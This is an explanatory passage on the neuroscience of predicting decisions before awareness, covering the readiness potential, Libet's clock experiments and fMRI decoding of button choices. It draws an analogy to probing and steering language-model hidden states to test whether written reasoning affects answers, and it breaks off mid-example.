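# Predicting Decisions Before Awareness: The Brain Evidence and Its Lessons for Machine Deliberation

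## Brain signals, decisions and machine reasoning: the background

Electrical activity in the human brain builds up before a person makes a voluntary movement, often by a second or more. Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this build-up in 1964, and in the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet reported that it starts before people say they felt the urge to move. Later researchers used brain scanners, and electrodes inside the brain, to forecast simple choices before people reported making them. Some scientists concluded that conscious thinking has no effect on what people do, but others dispute the evidence, the inference, or both. Researchers can also often forecast the answer of a language model, an AI system that generates text, from its internal computations before it has written out any reasoning. This raises a similar question about whether the written reasoning affects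 the answer.

### A case of perfect prediction

In *Why We Have Free Will*, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2015) describes a woman named Jill who, in the distant future, wears a brain-imaging cap for a month. Neuroscientists use its readings to predict everything she thinks and does, even when she tries to fool them. Suppose Jill receives two job offers that month. She compares the salaries, thinks about the two cities, phones a friend, and then announces that she will take the second job. The neuroscientists had predicted this choice an hour before she announced it. Did her deliberation make any difference to what she chose?

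The slip of paper isn't enough to settle this, because at least two explanations fit it. The brain activity under the cap may have been Jill's comparison of the offers, and the neuroscientists could see which one she was going to choose. Or some other process may have already selected the second job, while she compared the offers without affecting the outcome. Nahmias suggests that most people who hear the story imagine the cap recording Jill's reasoning itself. No existing brain recording predicts decisions nearly this well, but much weaker predictions are ambiguous in the same way.

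### Predictable, already settled, unaffected by deliberation

The brain experiments raise three questions: whether an observer could predict the choice, whether the brain had settled it before the person was aware of choosing, and whether deliberation affected it. Arguments about the experiments often treat an answer to one as an answer to another, though in ordinary life the answers can easily differ.

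Prediction requires only a reliable correlation. A waiter can write down "espresso" when a regular customer walks in, but the customer can still order tea, and will if the coffee machine is broken. Nahmias argues that brain activity four seconds before an act cannot in general determine the act, since people can react to changes in less time than that, as drivers do when they brake for a hazard.

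Even if the brain settles a choice before the person is aware of having decided, earlier conscious thought may have shaped that choice. Suppose someone weighs up two flats for a week, goes to bed undecided, and wakes up knowing which one she wants. Her brain may have settled the choice before she noticed, but the week of deliberation may be why she chose that flat. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* raises the same possibility for laboratory choices, where the moment that participants report may be the culmination of conscious deliberation that began earlier.

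Whether deliberation affects our choices is a question about causes. Balaguer (2019), in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, separates the worry that earlier events determine our decisions from the worry that our decisions do not cause our actions. The process that produces an action may start before the conscious decision and still include it. An early signal can then predict the action even though the conscious decision helps cause it. Unpredictability doesn't show that deliberation had an effect either, because a choice tipped by random noise can't be forecast and may owe nothing to deliberation.

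Each question needs different evidence. The accuracy of a forecast bears on whether a choice is predictable. To find out whether the choice was already settled, an experimenter has to give the person a late reason to change course and see whether they can. To find out whether deliberation mattered, an experimenter has to change only the deliberation and see whether the choice changes. Nahmias wrote in 2015 that neuroscience lacked the technical means to do this for the brain activity behind our weighing of future options. It is far easier with a language model, because the reasoning is written text that anyone can edit.

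### Words for choices and their causes

A *precursor* is any earlier state, in a brain or a model, that carries information about a later choice. A dinner guest's repeated glances at the clock are a precursor of leaving. The guest will probably leave soon, but a good conversation could still keep them until midnight.

*Commitment* is the point after which a choice is settled unless something new intervenes. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, give the example of a Dr. M who wants to attend two parties, in San Diego and San Francisco, at the same time. Wanting to attend both doesn't settle what he will do. After some thought, he commits by forming the intention to go to San Diego and starting to make travel plans, although a cancelled flight could still undo this. A person can commit to a movement before reaching its *point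 of no return*, after which they can no longer hold back the muscle contraction.

Something is *epiphenomenal* if a process produces it but it has no effect on the outcome of that process. A refrigerator's hum, for example, does nothing to cool the milk. To call deliberation epiphenomenal is to claim that Jill's comparison of the two jobs likewise had no effect on her decision. In *mediation*, by contrast, an earlier state affects an outcome by causing an intermediate step, which then causes the outcome. An alarm set for six leads to coffee at ten past, but only because it wakes somebody who makes the coffee. Someone who knew only the alarm setting could predict the coffee quite well, but would be wrong to conclude that waking up was irrelevant.

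An *arbitrary choice* is one between options that the chooser has no reason to rank. Balaguer's example is a shopper who wants tomato soup and takes one of ten identical cans from the shelf. In a *deliberate choice*, the chooser weighs reasons for options that differ in something they care about, as Jill does with her job offers. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, count everyday choices such as the route to work as deliberate, along with choices of career and life partner. Balaguer also describes "torn" decisions, where a person has reasons on both sides, cannot rank the options, and decides while still feeling torn. These blur the boundary, because the options matter to the chooser, which makes the choice deliberate, but the last step might be much like picking a soup can. Libet asked his participants for arbitrary choices, which is one reason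 to be careful in applying his result to Jill.

### Recording the brain before a movement

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise. The debate centres on the *readiness potential*, a slow negative drift in the EEG before self-initiated movements. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, put its start at 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the movement. It is about ten times weaker than the background noise, so researchers average many recordings to make it visible.

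Researchers use averaging to bring out the brain signal linked to a movement. A participant flexes a finger many times while a sensor on the muscle marks when each movement begins. Researchers then cut out a stretch of EEG around each onset. Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington (2018), in *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, give the example of a stretch from two seconds before the movement to half a second after it. The researchers align the stretches at movement onset and average them at each time point. Activity with no fixed timing relative to the movement largely cancels, while activity that recurs at the same point remains. If the noise is independent across recordings, averaging *N* of them reduces it by a factor of √*N*, so averaging a hundred recordings cuts it to a tenth.

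Averaging across trials can produce a shape that occurred on no single trial. If the voltage dropped in one sudden step on every trial, but at a different moment each time, the average would be a smooth slope. Schurger and colleagues therefore leave open whether the averaged potential is a clearer view of something present on every trial or a product of the averaging. The average is also subject to a selection effect, because it includes only stretches of EEG that ended in a movement. As Maoz and colleagues point out, researchers do not look for a movement every time the EEG drifts.

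Researchers disagree about when during this drift the brain commits to moving. On the *early-decision account*, the brain has decided to move when the readiness potential begins. On the *late-decision account*, it decides only when activity crosses a threshold, shortly before the movement. Researchers also use the word "decision" differently. Armstrong and colleagues reserve it for a person's final commitment to a movement, whereas Schurger and colleagues use "decision to move" for a hypothetical neural event that may or may not come with a conscious experience.

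To compare the timing of brain activity with that of conscious intention, Libet had participants watch a fast clock and say afterwards where its moving dot had been when they first felt the urge or intention to move. Researchers call this *reported decision time* W. Triggiani and colleagues warn that at least four times are involved: when the brain state behind an intention begins, when the person becomes conscious of the intention, what time the person reports, and when the person makes the report. All four may differ. W is the reported time. People would most like to know when the person became conscious of the intention, but no recording shows that moment.

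Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is much better at showing where brain activity occurs than when. It detects changes in blood oxygen that follow the firing of neurons. This response peaks about four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes some 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline, according to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026). The change is also small, typically under one per cent of the signal. Because a scan mostly reflects neural activity from several seconds earlier, researchers have to count backwards to date that activity. The delay varies between people and brain regions, and standard models can misjudge the timing by a second or two. An error of that size matters little for mapping the language areas but a good deal for establishing which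 of two events came first.

The most direct method records single neurons through fine electrodes inside the brain. Surgeons implant electrodes in some patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, to find where the seizures start, and some of these patients have taken part in experiments. Researchers can then count individual firings, and the build-up before a movement appears as a gradual change in how often certain neurons fire. These experiments are limited to a small number of patients and to the brain areas where their doctors needed electrodes.

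### Decoders and chance level

A *decoder* is a statistical classifier that researchers train to read a choice from recorded brain activity. Each recording is turned into a list of numbers, for instance one for every electrode at every time point. The decoder is trained on many of these lists, each labeled with the choice that was made (such as left or right button), and finds weights that separate the two groups. Researchers then test it on recordings left out of training, because it could score well on the training data by fitting chance patterns in them. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes a common split, with 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing.

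Blind guessing between two equally common options succeeds half the time, so chance level is 50%. In a finite test, though, accuracy varies by luck. Over *n* independent guesses, its standard deviation is √(0.25/*n*), or five percentage points for a hundred guesses, so a guesser will quite often score 57%. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, which decoded two pairs of image categories from EEG, set its threshold for above-chance accuracy at about 60% for one pair and 64% for the other. Another way to set a threshold is to shuffle the labels, which removes any real relation between them and the data, and rerun the whole analysis. *Distinct and content-specific neural representations of self- and other-produced actions* did this 10,000 times for each participant and brain region.

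A decoder's accuracy is "significantly above chance" when luck is unlikely to explain it, even if the accuracy is low. An accuracy of 53% over 2,000 test trials is very unlikely to be a fluke, but the decoder is still wrong on 47% of trials.

### Reading and steering a language model

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called a *hidden state* or activation, for every position in the text. The model then uses the last layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

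Many models produce *written reasoning*, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The model computes each new token from the text before it, including this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the answer. The question about Jill, applied to machines, is whether the reasoning does change the answer in a particular case.

To look for an answer that precedes the reasoning, researchers use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train to read some variable from a model's hidden states. It is the counterpart of the brain decoder. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, take the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning starts. They average these states over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

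*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The result *w* is a direction in the space of hidden states. For a new question, the researchers measure how closely the hidden state points along *w* by taking the cosine of the angle between them, and a higher score counts towards "yes". Researchers keep probes simple because, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains, a simple probe can read what a state encodes without learning to solve the task itself.

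Plain accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much rarer than the other. In that same work, the outcome of interest occurred in 17% of cases on average for one model, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time while detecting nothing. Researchers therefore often report the *AUC* (also called AUROC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, three "yes" questions and two "no" questions form six pairs of one "yes" and one "no". If the "yes" question has the higher score in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a value of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of the predictions are correct. Some brain researchers also report AUC for their decoders.

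A successful probe finds only a precursor, because probes test whether information is present in the hidden states, not whether the model uses it (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). To test for use, researchers turn to *steering*, in which they add a chosen vector to the hidden states and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Cox and colleagues change each hidden state *x* after the prompt to *x* + *αw*, where the size of *α* sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction, towards "yes" or "no". Because any large enough push can disrupt a model, they compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length at right angles to *w*. If pushing along *w* flips many more answers, the direction has some specific influence on the answer. A weak effect is harder to interpret because, as *ChainSearch* (2026) cautions, the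 direction that a probe recovers may not be the best one for steering.

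## Timing the readiness potential against the reported moment of deciding

In May 1964 Kornhuber and his doctoral student Deecke were frustrated that their colleagues studied the brain only as something that reacts to stimuli. They wanted to record what it does before a person moves voluntarily. But averaging EEG recordings requires a common time point, and nobody can tell in advance when a spontaneous movement will come. As Deecke recalls in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*, Kornhuber's solution was to store the EEG on magnetic tape together with the electrical activity of the muscle, and then play the tape backwards. The muscle signal now came first and could trigger the averaging of the EEG that had preceded it. Their recorder could not play in reverse, so they took the reels off and turned them around.

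In *Brain potential changes in voluntary and passive movements in humans* (1965), Kornhuber and Deecke reported 94 experiments on 12 healthy people, with more than 100 movements in each record. A slow negative shift in brain potential began 1.25 to 1.5 seconds before people flexed a finger at moments of their own choosing. To test whether this shift occurred only before voluntary movements, the experimenters also pulled the finger with a string over a pulley. They found no such shift before these passive movements.

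The readiness potential began more than a second before the movement, which seemed a long time to prepare to bend a finger. Libet (1999) later wrote that, on the traditional view, conscious will should appear before the readiness potential or at its onset, and so command the brain to act. He found it intuitively unlikely that people consciously decide that early, and set out to measure when they do.

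### Libet's experiment

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) studied six students, one of whom produced signals too poor for much use. Each student faced a small round screen on which a spot of light circled once every 2.56 seconds. Marks around the edge divided the circle into 60 "seconds", each lasting about 43 milliseconds. The student looked at the centre of the screen, waited for the spot to complete one turn, and then abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, Libet's team also told the students to "let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning or concentrating on when to move.

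A few seconds after each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. In some sessions they read a position off the dial. In others the spot stopped somewhere, and they said whether the urge had come before or after the spot was at that position. Both methods gave similar times. Electrodes over the forearm muscle marked the start of the movement, which counted as time zero. In one series, a student's reports averaged 2.1 dial seconds before the muscle signal, which gives a W of −90 ms.

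A series consisted of 40 movements. The team averaged the 40 reports into one W and the 40 stretches of EEG into one curve, so they had individual values for the reports but not for the brain signal. After each series they asked whether the student had planned any of the movements in advance. They sorted the series by these answers and by the shape of the curve:

| Series | Number of series | Onset of readiness potential | W | Lead of the brain signal |
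|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some movements preplanned (type I) | 12 | −1,025 ms | −233 ms | about 800 ms |
| None preplanned, most common curve (type II) | 20 | −535 ms | −192 ms | about 350 ms |
| None preplanned, late-starting curve (type III) | 5 | −270 ms | −183 ms | about 90 ms |

"Preplanned" is a loose label for the first row, since the students recalled planning only a minority of those movements. The link between planning and an earlier onset is also less certain than the table suggests. Schurger and colleagues cite a later experiment with more participants that found the opposite.

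Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain's initiation of a spontaneous voluntary act of this kind "can and usually does begin unconsciously". By "unconsciously" they meant only that the process was not part of the person's reportable experience. They also wrote that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act" before the person is aware of a decision. Preparing for a movement need not involve commitment to it, but many later readers kept only the claim that the brain "decides" to initiate the act. In the 1983 paper, Libet and colleagues extended their conclusion to other spontaneous acts performed without deliberation. They left open that people may consciously veto a movement after W, and that conscious thought may initiate acts that follow deliberation.

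Deecke thought that Libet's experiment missed the important decision. In his view, the participants had made it before the recordings began, when they agreed to follow the instructions, and then had only to choose when to make each of a long run of identical movements.

### Errors in the clock report

The nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt had used a similar clock to study how people time sounds, and knew that their reports were inaccurate. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, review the method's history and treat each report as a sum:

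*reported time* = *time of the event* + *latency* + *bias*

The error in a reported time combines latency, which is how long the event takes to reach awareness, and bias, which is anything that distorts the reading of a moving pointer and can make the report too early or too late. When the event is a sound, experimenters know when it happened and can measure the total error. Average errors in different experiments range from 166 ms too early to 95 ms too late. In one experiment, a typical participant's reports of a sound varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Participants in that experiment also timed their decisions to press a key, and they placed 10–15% of those decisions after the keypress.

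To control for such errors, Libet's team ran separate series in which the students kept still, received a faint pulse on the back of the hand at a random moment, and reported where the spot had been when they felt it. On average they placed the pulse 47 ms too early. Subtracting this error moves the average W from about −200 ms to −150 ms, which lengthens the brain signal's lead. But the subtraction is valid only if an urge and a pulse have the same latency and bias, and Han and colleagues point out that the latencies may well differ.

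The correction also depends on how the experimenters train people. Triggiani and colleagues describe a full replication from 2018 in which W was 105 ms later than Libet's. The reported times of the skin pulse were 193 ms later than his, which put them after the pulse instead of before it. Libet's subtraction would move the replication's W about 145 ms earlier, to roughly −245 ms, whereas it moved his own W about 50 ms later. The replicators suspected that the results differed because they had not trained participants on skin pulses. Libet's students had practised with the pulses and were told afterwards how accurate their reports had been.

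W also depends on the experimental set-up. According to Han and colleagues, a faster pointer or sparser markings bring W closer to the keypress. Triggiani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of almost 40 experiments, which found that the gap between W and the reported time of the movement was 28 ms longer when the instructions mentioned an "urge" instead of an "intention". The average W ranges from −355 ms to −74 ms in the individual experiments they discuss.

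Replications have generally confirmed that the readiness potential starts before W. Timing errors as large as those measured for sounds would not close a gap of 350 ms, but they make its length uncertain, and they could reverse the order in the five series where the lead was only about 90 ms. Researchers can measure the error for a sound but not for an urge.

### How people arrive at a reported time

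People may also use things that happen after a decision to work out when they made it. Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, had 25 people press a key while watching the clock in virtual reality. In blocks of trials where a tone followed the keypress by 250 ms, participants reported later times for both the keypress and the decision to press. The tone was predictable, so expecting it may have had the same effect as hearing it. Either way, the reported time of the decision depended partly on something other than the decision.

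Attention also has large effects. Han and colleagues describe an experiment in which people pressed a key that set off a sound, and learnt only after the keypress whether to report the time of the keypress or the sound. The reported times of the two almost merged at a point between them. People who knew beforehand which one to report were much less biased.

Paying attention to a decision may change the brain signal too. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the early part of the readiness potential was larger when participants had to report their decision and no tone followed. Libet and colleagues had found similar onset times whether students reported the urge, the movement or nothing, but signals with similar onsets can still differ in size. The signal can also occur without an urge that the person notices. Triggiani and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which eight people counted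 down from 3,521 in threes while the experimenters watched for small hand movements that the participants didn't notice making. Readiness potentials preceded these movements as well, though they were smaller on average.

Some researchers go further and suspect that there is often no earlier urge to report. They think people notice that they have moved, infer that they intended to, and pick a plausible time just before the movement. Libet's team had some evidence against this. Students sometimes said that a movement had surprised them, which suggests that they did not invent an urge for every act. W was also about 50 ms earlier in sessions where the students had first practised timing the movement itself. If attention to the movement distorted their reports, we would expect W to be later.

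A more direct test is to ask people about their intentions before they move. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, gave people one minute to type as many words as possible from a category such as animals. At unpredictable moments between words, the researchers interrupted them with a tone and an on-screen question about whether they were about to type their next word. If they answered yes, they had to type the word. Because of the interruption, the researchers used each person's usual pace at that stage of the minute to estimate when the next word would have come. The chance of a "yes" reached 50% at 1,081 ms before that estimated moment in the first experiment, with 23 people, and at 1,295 ms before it in the second, with 28.

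These times are far earlier than Libet's W, and Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be able to detect an intention when asked about it well before it is strong enough to notice unprompted. Alternatively, having acted may lead people to report their intention as later than it was. The times are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 395 to 1,766 ms in the first experiment. They are also measured from typing that never took place, and a "yes" may partly reflect having found a word rather than being about to move. Comparing 1,081 ms with Libet's 535 ms is therefore not enough to conclude that awareness came first.

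The EEG recordings from 26 of the participants are more informative about the reconstruction theory. In the second before the tone, a negative drift resembling the readiness potential was stronger when people went on to answer "yes" than when they answered "no", a medium-sized difference (Cohen's *d* = 0.53). They had not yet typed the word, so they could not have inferred their intention from typing it. This is good evidence that reports of intention are not always made up afterwards. Libet's participants gave their reports after moving, however, so those reports may still have been reconstructed. The researchers were also puzzled that the drift was larger before the tones than before ordinary typing, since randomly timed interruptions should have blurred it and made it smaller.

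If people consult something when they report an intention, it may be feeling in the hand. Some theories hold that signals from the body help to tip an arbitrary choice, in which case numbing the hand should delay both the urge and the movement. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, had 78 people hold a hand and forearm in cold (10 °C) or comfortably warm (30 °C) water for 20 seconds before blocks of the clock task. W averaged −76 ms after cooling the hand that pressed the key, −67 ms after cooling the other hand, and −77 ms after warm water. People waited about 4.5 seconds before pressing in all three conditions. The Bayes factor for an effect on W was 0.06, so the data were about 17 times more probable if the water made no difference. The researchers caution that the cooling was mild, and that pain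 may have sped people up while numbness slowed them down.

Another candidate cue is the brain's preparation for the movement. In *Tuning into the brain* (2025), a team reanalysed five of its published experiments and argued that the readiness potential may supply information for the report of an intention, and in some settings may even trigger it. The potential would be a useful cue because it is one of the last stages of brain activity before a movement. If this is right, the readiness potential would start before W because people need some of that activity to form the report. Its lead would then reflect how long the report takes to form, and would be weak evidence that the brain had decided without the person. Huang and colleagues' EEG result fits this proposal, but it is a correlation. A proper test would require changing the brain activity and seeing whether the report moved with it.

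### When does a gradual curve begin?

Libet's comparison also needs a starting time for the readiness potential. One investigator judged the onset of the main shift by eye and a second checked it. This works well for a flat line that turns sharply downwards. But as Schurger and colleagues observe, some published readiness potentials look like straight ramps and others like exponential curves, and an exponential curve has no sharp turn. Traced back in time, it gets ever closer to the baseline without reaching it, so any choice of starting point is a convention.

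A simple model shows how much the convention matters. Suppose that the voltage at time *t* is

*V*(*t*) = −*A* e^(*t*/*τ*)

where *t* is negative before the movement, *A* is the size of the signal at movement onset, and *τ* sets how quickly it grows. If an observer can first detect the signal when its size reaches *c*, the apparent onset is at

*t* = −*τ* ln(*A*/*c*)

With *A* = 10 microvolts and *τ* = 300 ms, an observer who needs 2 microvolts to detect the signal will place its onset at −483 ms, while one who needs only 1 microvolt will place it at −691 ms. Averaging four times as many movements halves the noise, so it could produce this 208 ms shift without any change in the brain.

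Libet's team also measured onset as the point after which 90% of the area under the curve lies. This gives a definite answer even for an exponential, but the 90% is arbitrary. In the model above, it puts the onset at −691 ms, whereas 80% would give −483 ms and 95% would give −899 ms. In Libet's data, measuring by area instead of by eye made a real difference for the type I series, where the curve rises gradually. Their average onset was −1,025 ms by eye and −784 ms by area. For the type II series, where the curve shifts more abruptly, the two averages were almost the same, at −535 and −527 ms. The 350 ms lead for unplanned movements therefore depends less on how onset is measured than the 800 ms lead for the others does.

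### What an averaged curve can hide

Even a sharp onset in the averaged signal would not show when the signal started on any single trial. For example, a person might make four movements, with the brain signal dropping in one sudden step 800, 600, 400 and 200 ms before them, respectively, and feel the urge to move at exactly the moment of each drop. The average W would be −500 ms, but the averaged signal would start to fall at −800 ms because of the earliest drop. The signal would therefore appear to precede the urge by 300 ms, although the two coincided on every trial.

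Libet and colleagues considered whether a few unusually early trials had distorted their curves. They replied that the averaged onset came before the average W in all 37 series, and that in 26 of the 36 series they checked, no individual report was earlier than the averaged onset. These are reasonable answers to that worry, but they don't rule out a wide spread of starting times, since the four imaginary movements would pass both checks.

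In Libet's data, the standard error for a series of 40 reports was typically about 20 ms, which implies that individual reports had a standard deviation of about 126 ms (20 × √40). Suppose that the signal stepped down at each reported urge and that the times of these urges followed a bell curve. A tenth of the steps would then have happened at least 160 ms before the average W, and an observer might well place the onset of the averaged curve around there. On these assumptions, averaging alone could produce a little under half of the 350 ms lead.

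Single-trial recordings could settle the matter, but attempts to obtain them have so far failed because EEG is too noisy. Schurger and colleagues review several. In one, the supposed readiness potentials had no consistent timing relative to the movement and looked just like ordinary fluctuations of a resting brain. Other teams tried to detect the signal in real time but predicted movements only modestly better than chance. False alarms make the results hard to interpret. If no movement follows a drift that resembles a readiness potential, the drift may have been noise or a real readiness potential that failed to start a movement.

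Libet's team also discussed the idea that randomly varying activity has to reach a threshold before the brain decides, perhaps at about W, the reported moment of deciding. They answered that something must still push the activity towards the threshold when the averaged readiness potential begins. Proponents of later random-fluctuation models dispute this.

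## Predicting choices from brain scans and single neurons

Libet's students chose when to move but always made the same movement, so the readiness potential could show only that a movement was coming. It also preceded the reported urge by so little that errors in the clock reports mattered. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues addressed both problems in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. They gave people a choice between two buttons and used fMRI to look for signs of that choice many seconds earlier.

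### Left or right, seconds ahead

Participants in the scanner watched a stream of consonants, with a new one appearing every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose the left or right button and pressed it at once with the index finger of that hand. They also had to remember which letter was on the screen when they made their decision. After the press, they chose from the last three letters and a hash sign for "none of these". The letters marked the time of the decision, as the rotating spot did in Libet's experiment, but they came in a random order so that nobody could plan to press at a particular letter. Participants reported making 88.6% of their decisions within the last second before the press.

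Participants waited an average of 21.6 seconds before pressing a button, which kept the slow blood response to one press from overlapping with the response to the next. The team told them to relax and not to be too eager to press. *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) reports that the team tested 36 people beforehand and scanned 14 who pressed the two buttons about equally often without being told to. The team later excluded two, one who favoured the right button and one who picked the hash sign after about a quarter of her presses.

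The scanner took an image every two seconds, dividing the brain into 3 mm cubes called voxels. The team scanned in ten runs of five minutes and analysed small spheres of voxels, one sphere at a time. For each run, they estimated how strongly each voxel in the sphere responded at 13 time points, from 10 seconds before a press to 16 seconds after it, separately for left and right presses. This gave one "left" pattern and one "right" pattern per run at each time point. They trained a decoder on the patterns from nine runs, had it label the two patterns from the tenth, and repeated this until every run had served as the test. Then they moved on to the next sphere. This produced a map of how well each part of the brain predicted the choice at each moment.

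While people were pressing a button, activity patterns in the motor cortex and the supplementary motor area (SMA), which helps to prepare movements, revealed which button they had chosen. Before the decision, patterns in two other regions predicted the choice with about 60% accuracy: the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and a parietal region on the brain's inner surface, stretching from the precuneus to the posterior cingulate cortex. The frontopolar signal predicted the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Since the blood response lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the activity itself occurred up to 10 seconds before the decision. Neither region was more active overall before left presses than before right ones, so only the fine pattern of activity carried the information.

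No known error in reporting the time of a decision is as large as 7 seconds. The short list of letters might have biased people towards late reports, so eight participants later repeated the task and could choose any consonant. They still reported deciding less than a second before they pressed the button.

The team also tried to predict when people would decide. The SMA and the neighbouring pre-SMA predicted this best, from about 5 seconds ahead. In one test, a decoder had to distinguish pre-SMA patterns recorded 6 seconds before the decision from those recorded 10 seconds before it, and was right 56.7% of the time. The frontopolar cortex carried information about timing only just before the decision. The regions that predicted *when* were mostly different from those that predicted *which*, although Soon also found some information about the button in the SMA from about 5 seconds ahead.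 Neither forecast implies the other, since someone who is sure to press within five seconds may still be open to either button, and someone who leans towards the left button may not press anything for another minute.

Soon and colleagues tentatively inferred a causal chain from the order in which the regions became predictive, with the choice beginning in the frontopolar cortex, passing to the parietal region and then to the SMA, and reaching awareness last. They supported this with a second experiment, in which seven people chose a button when a cue told them to, held the choice in mind for 4 to 10 seconds, and pressed the button at a second cue. Activity in the frontopolar cortex predicted the choice while people were making it, and activity in the precuneus predicted it only while they were holding it in mind. The team suggested that the frontopolar cortex makes the decision and the precuneus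 stores it. But these people were choosing consciously, so predictive frontopolar activity can accompany a conscious choice. The evidence that this activity was unconscious in the main experiment comes entirely from participants' reports.

### A finer scanner and a choice of sums

The same group repeated the button experiment in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI* (Bode, He and colleagues, 2011), using a scanner with a much stronger magnet, which allowed voxels of 1 mm. They scanned only the frontopolar region and analysed data from 11 people. They could predict the choice from about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision, and accuracy peaked at 57% just before it. The predictive spot was on the left side of the brain, whereas in 2008 it had been on the right. The team thought that signal loss near the sinuses might have hidden other informative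 areas.

In the finer scans, the patterns in successive images became more alike as the decision approached, reaching a correlation of 0.44, and also became more informative about the choice. Bode and colleagues suggested that an unconscious process drifts slowly towards one option and becomes a conscious decision once the pattern is stable enough.

The researchers did more than most to find out what participants had been thinking. In a questionnaire after the scan, participants rated their own spontaneity at 3.3 out of 4 on average, and none reported thinking about the decisions between presses. But only two of the 11 said they had never decided early and then waited. Eight chose the next-lowest rating for how often they had done so, and one chose a higher rating. Early decisions could matter because the decoder's accuracy was so close to chance. If people had consciously picked a button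 early in 14% of trials, and the decoder read all of those correctly while guessing at the rest, it would score 57%. Real decoders make errors, so reaching that score would take a larger share of early choices. Conscious planning would probably show up in the motor cortex, however, and the 2008 team found no sign of the choice there before the decision, which is some evidence against this explanation.

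Early activity before a button press might reflect preparation to move the left or right hand. In a 2013 experiment, the group therefore asked people to decide spontaneously whether to add or subtract two numbers, and designed the task so that this choice did not determine which hand they answered with. The decoder again reached about 60% accuracy up to 4 seconds before the reported decision, using activity in the medial frontopolar cortex and the precuneus. Soon reports that these regions partly overlap with the default mode network, a set of areas most active when people are not busy with an outside task. The result makes hand preparation an unlikely explanation, but the task is not much closer to ordinary decisions, since people had no more reason to add than to subtract.

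### How much a forecast of 60% tells an observer

A decoder that is right 60% of the time gets ten more choices right in every hundred than a coin would. Information theory offers a more exact measure. One *bit* is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. If a forecast of such a choice is right with probability *p*, and equally often wrong in both directions, it carries

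*I* = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. With *p* = 0.6 this is 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 of a bit. With *p* = 0.8 it is 1 − 0.258 − 0.464, or about 0.28. The second forecast has three times the advantage over chance but carries almost ten times the information. A forecast of 57%, the peak in the replication, carries about 0.014 of a bit.

Even these figures flatter the scans, because the decoder never had to predict a single press. A run contained around ten choices, so each test pattern combined about five left presses or about five right ones. Averaging makes a faint signal easier to detect. In a simple model with bell-curve noise that varies independently from press to press, accuracy on an average of *k* presses is

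accuracy = Φ(*s*√*k*)

where *s* is the strength of the signal in one press and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. An accuracy of 60% with *k* = 5 gives *s* ≈ 0.11, and a single press (*k* = 1) would then yield an accuracy of about 55%. That is worth roughly 0.006 of a bit. The model is crude, but it shows why 60% should not be read as the chance of guessing someone's next choice.

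A statistically reliable forecast also doesn't show that the brain has decided. At least three different processes would produce 60% accuracy. The brain may make every choice 7 seconds early but leave a trace so faint in the scan that the decoder often misreads it. It may make only one choice in five that early, so that the decoder guesses the rest (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). Or it may make none of them that early, and the early activity may only make one choice more likely, so that a person who leans left later presses left six times in ten.

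Better recordings should push accuracy towards 100% if the early activity reflects a settled choice, but if it is only a bias, even a perfect recording would fall short of that. Soon et al. found that combining the two predictive regions raised accuracy above that of either one, so the limit is higher than the single-region figures, but the experiment doesn't show how much higher. A small bias should also have the most influence on arbitrary choices, because there are no reasons to choose otherwise.

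### Does the decoder pick up the previous choice?

When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they typically switch about 60% of the time instead of half the time. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013), in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?*, argued that this habit might explain the predictions from brain activity. If the last choice leaves a trace in the brain, and people tend to switch, then a decoder could detect the last choice and appear to predict the next one.

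They gave an example of ten choices between adding (A) and subtracting (S):

S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

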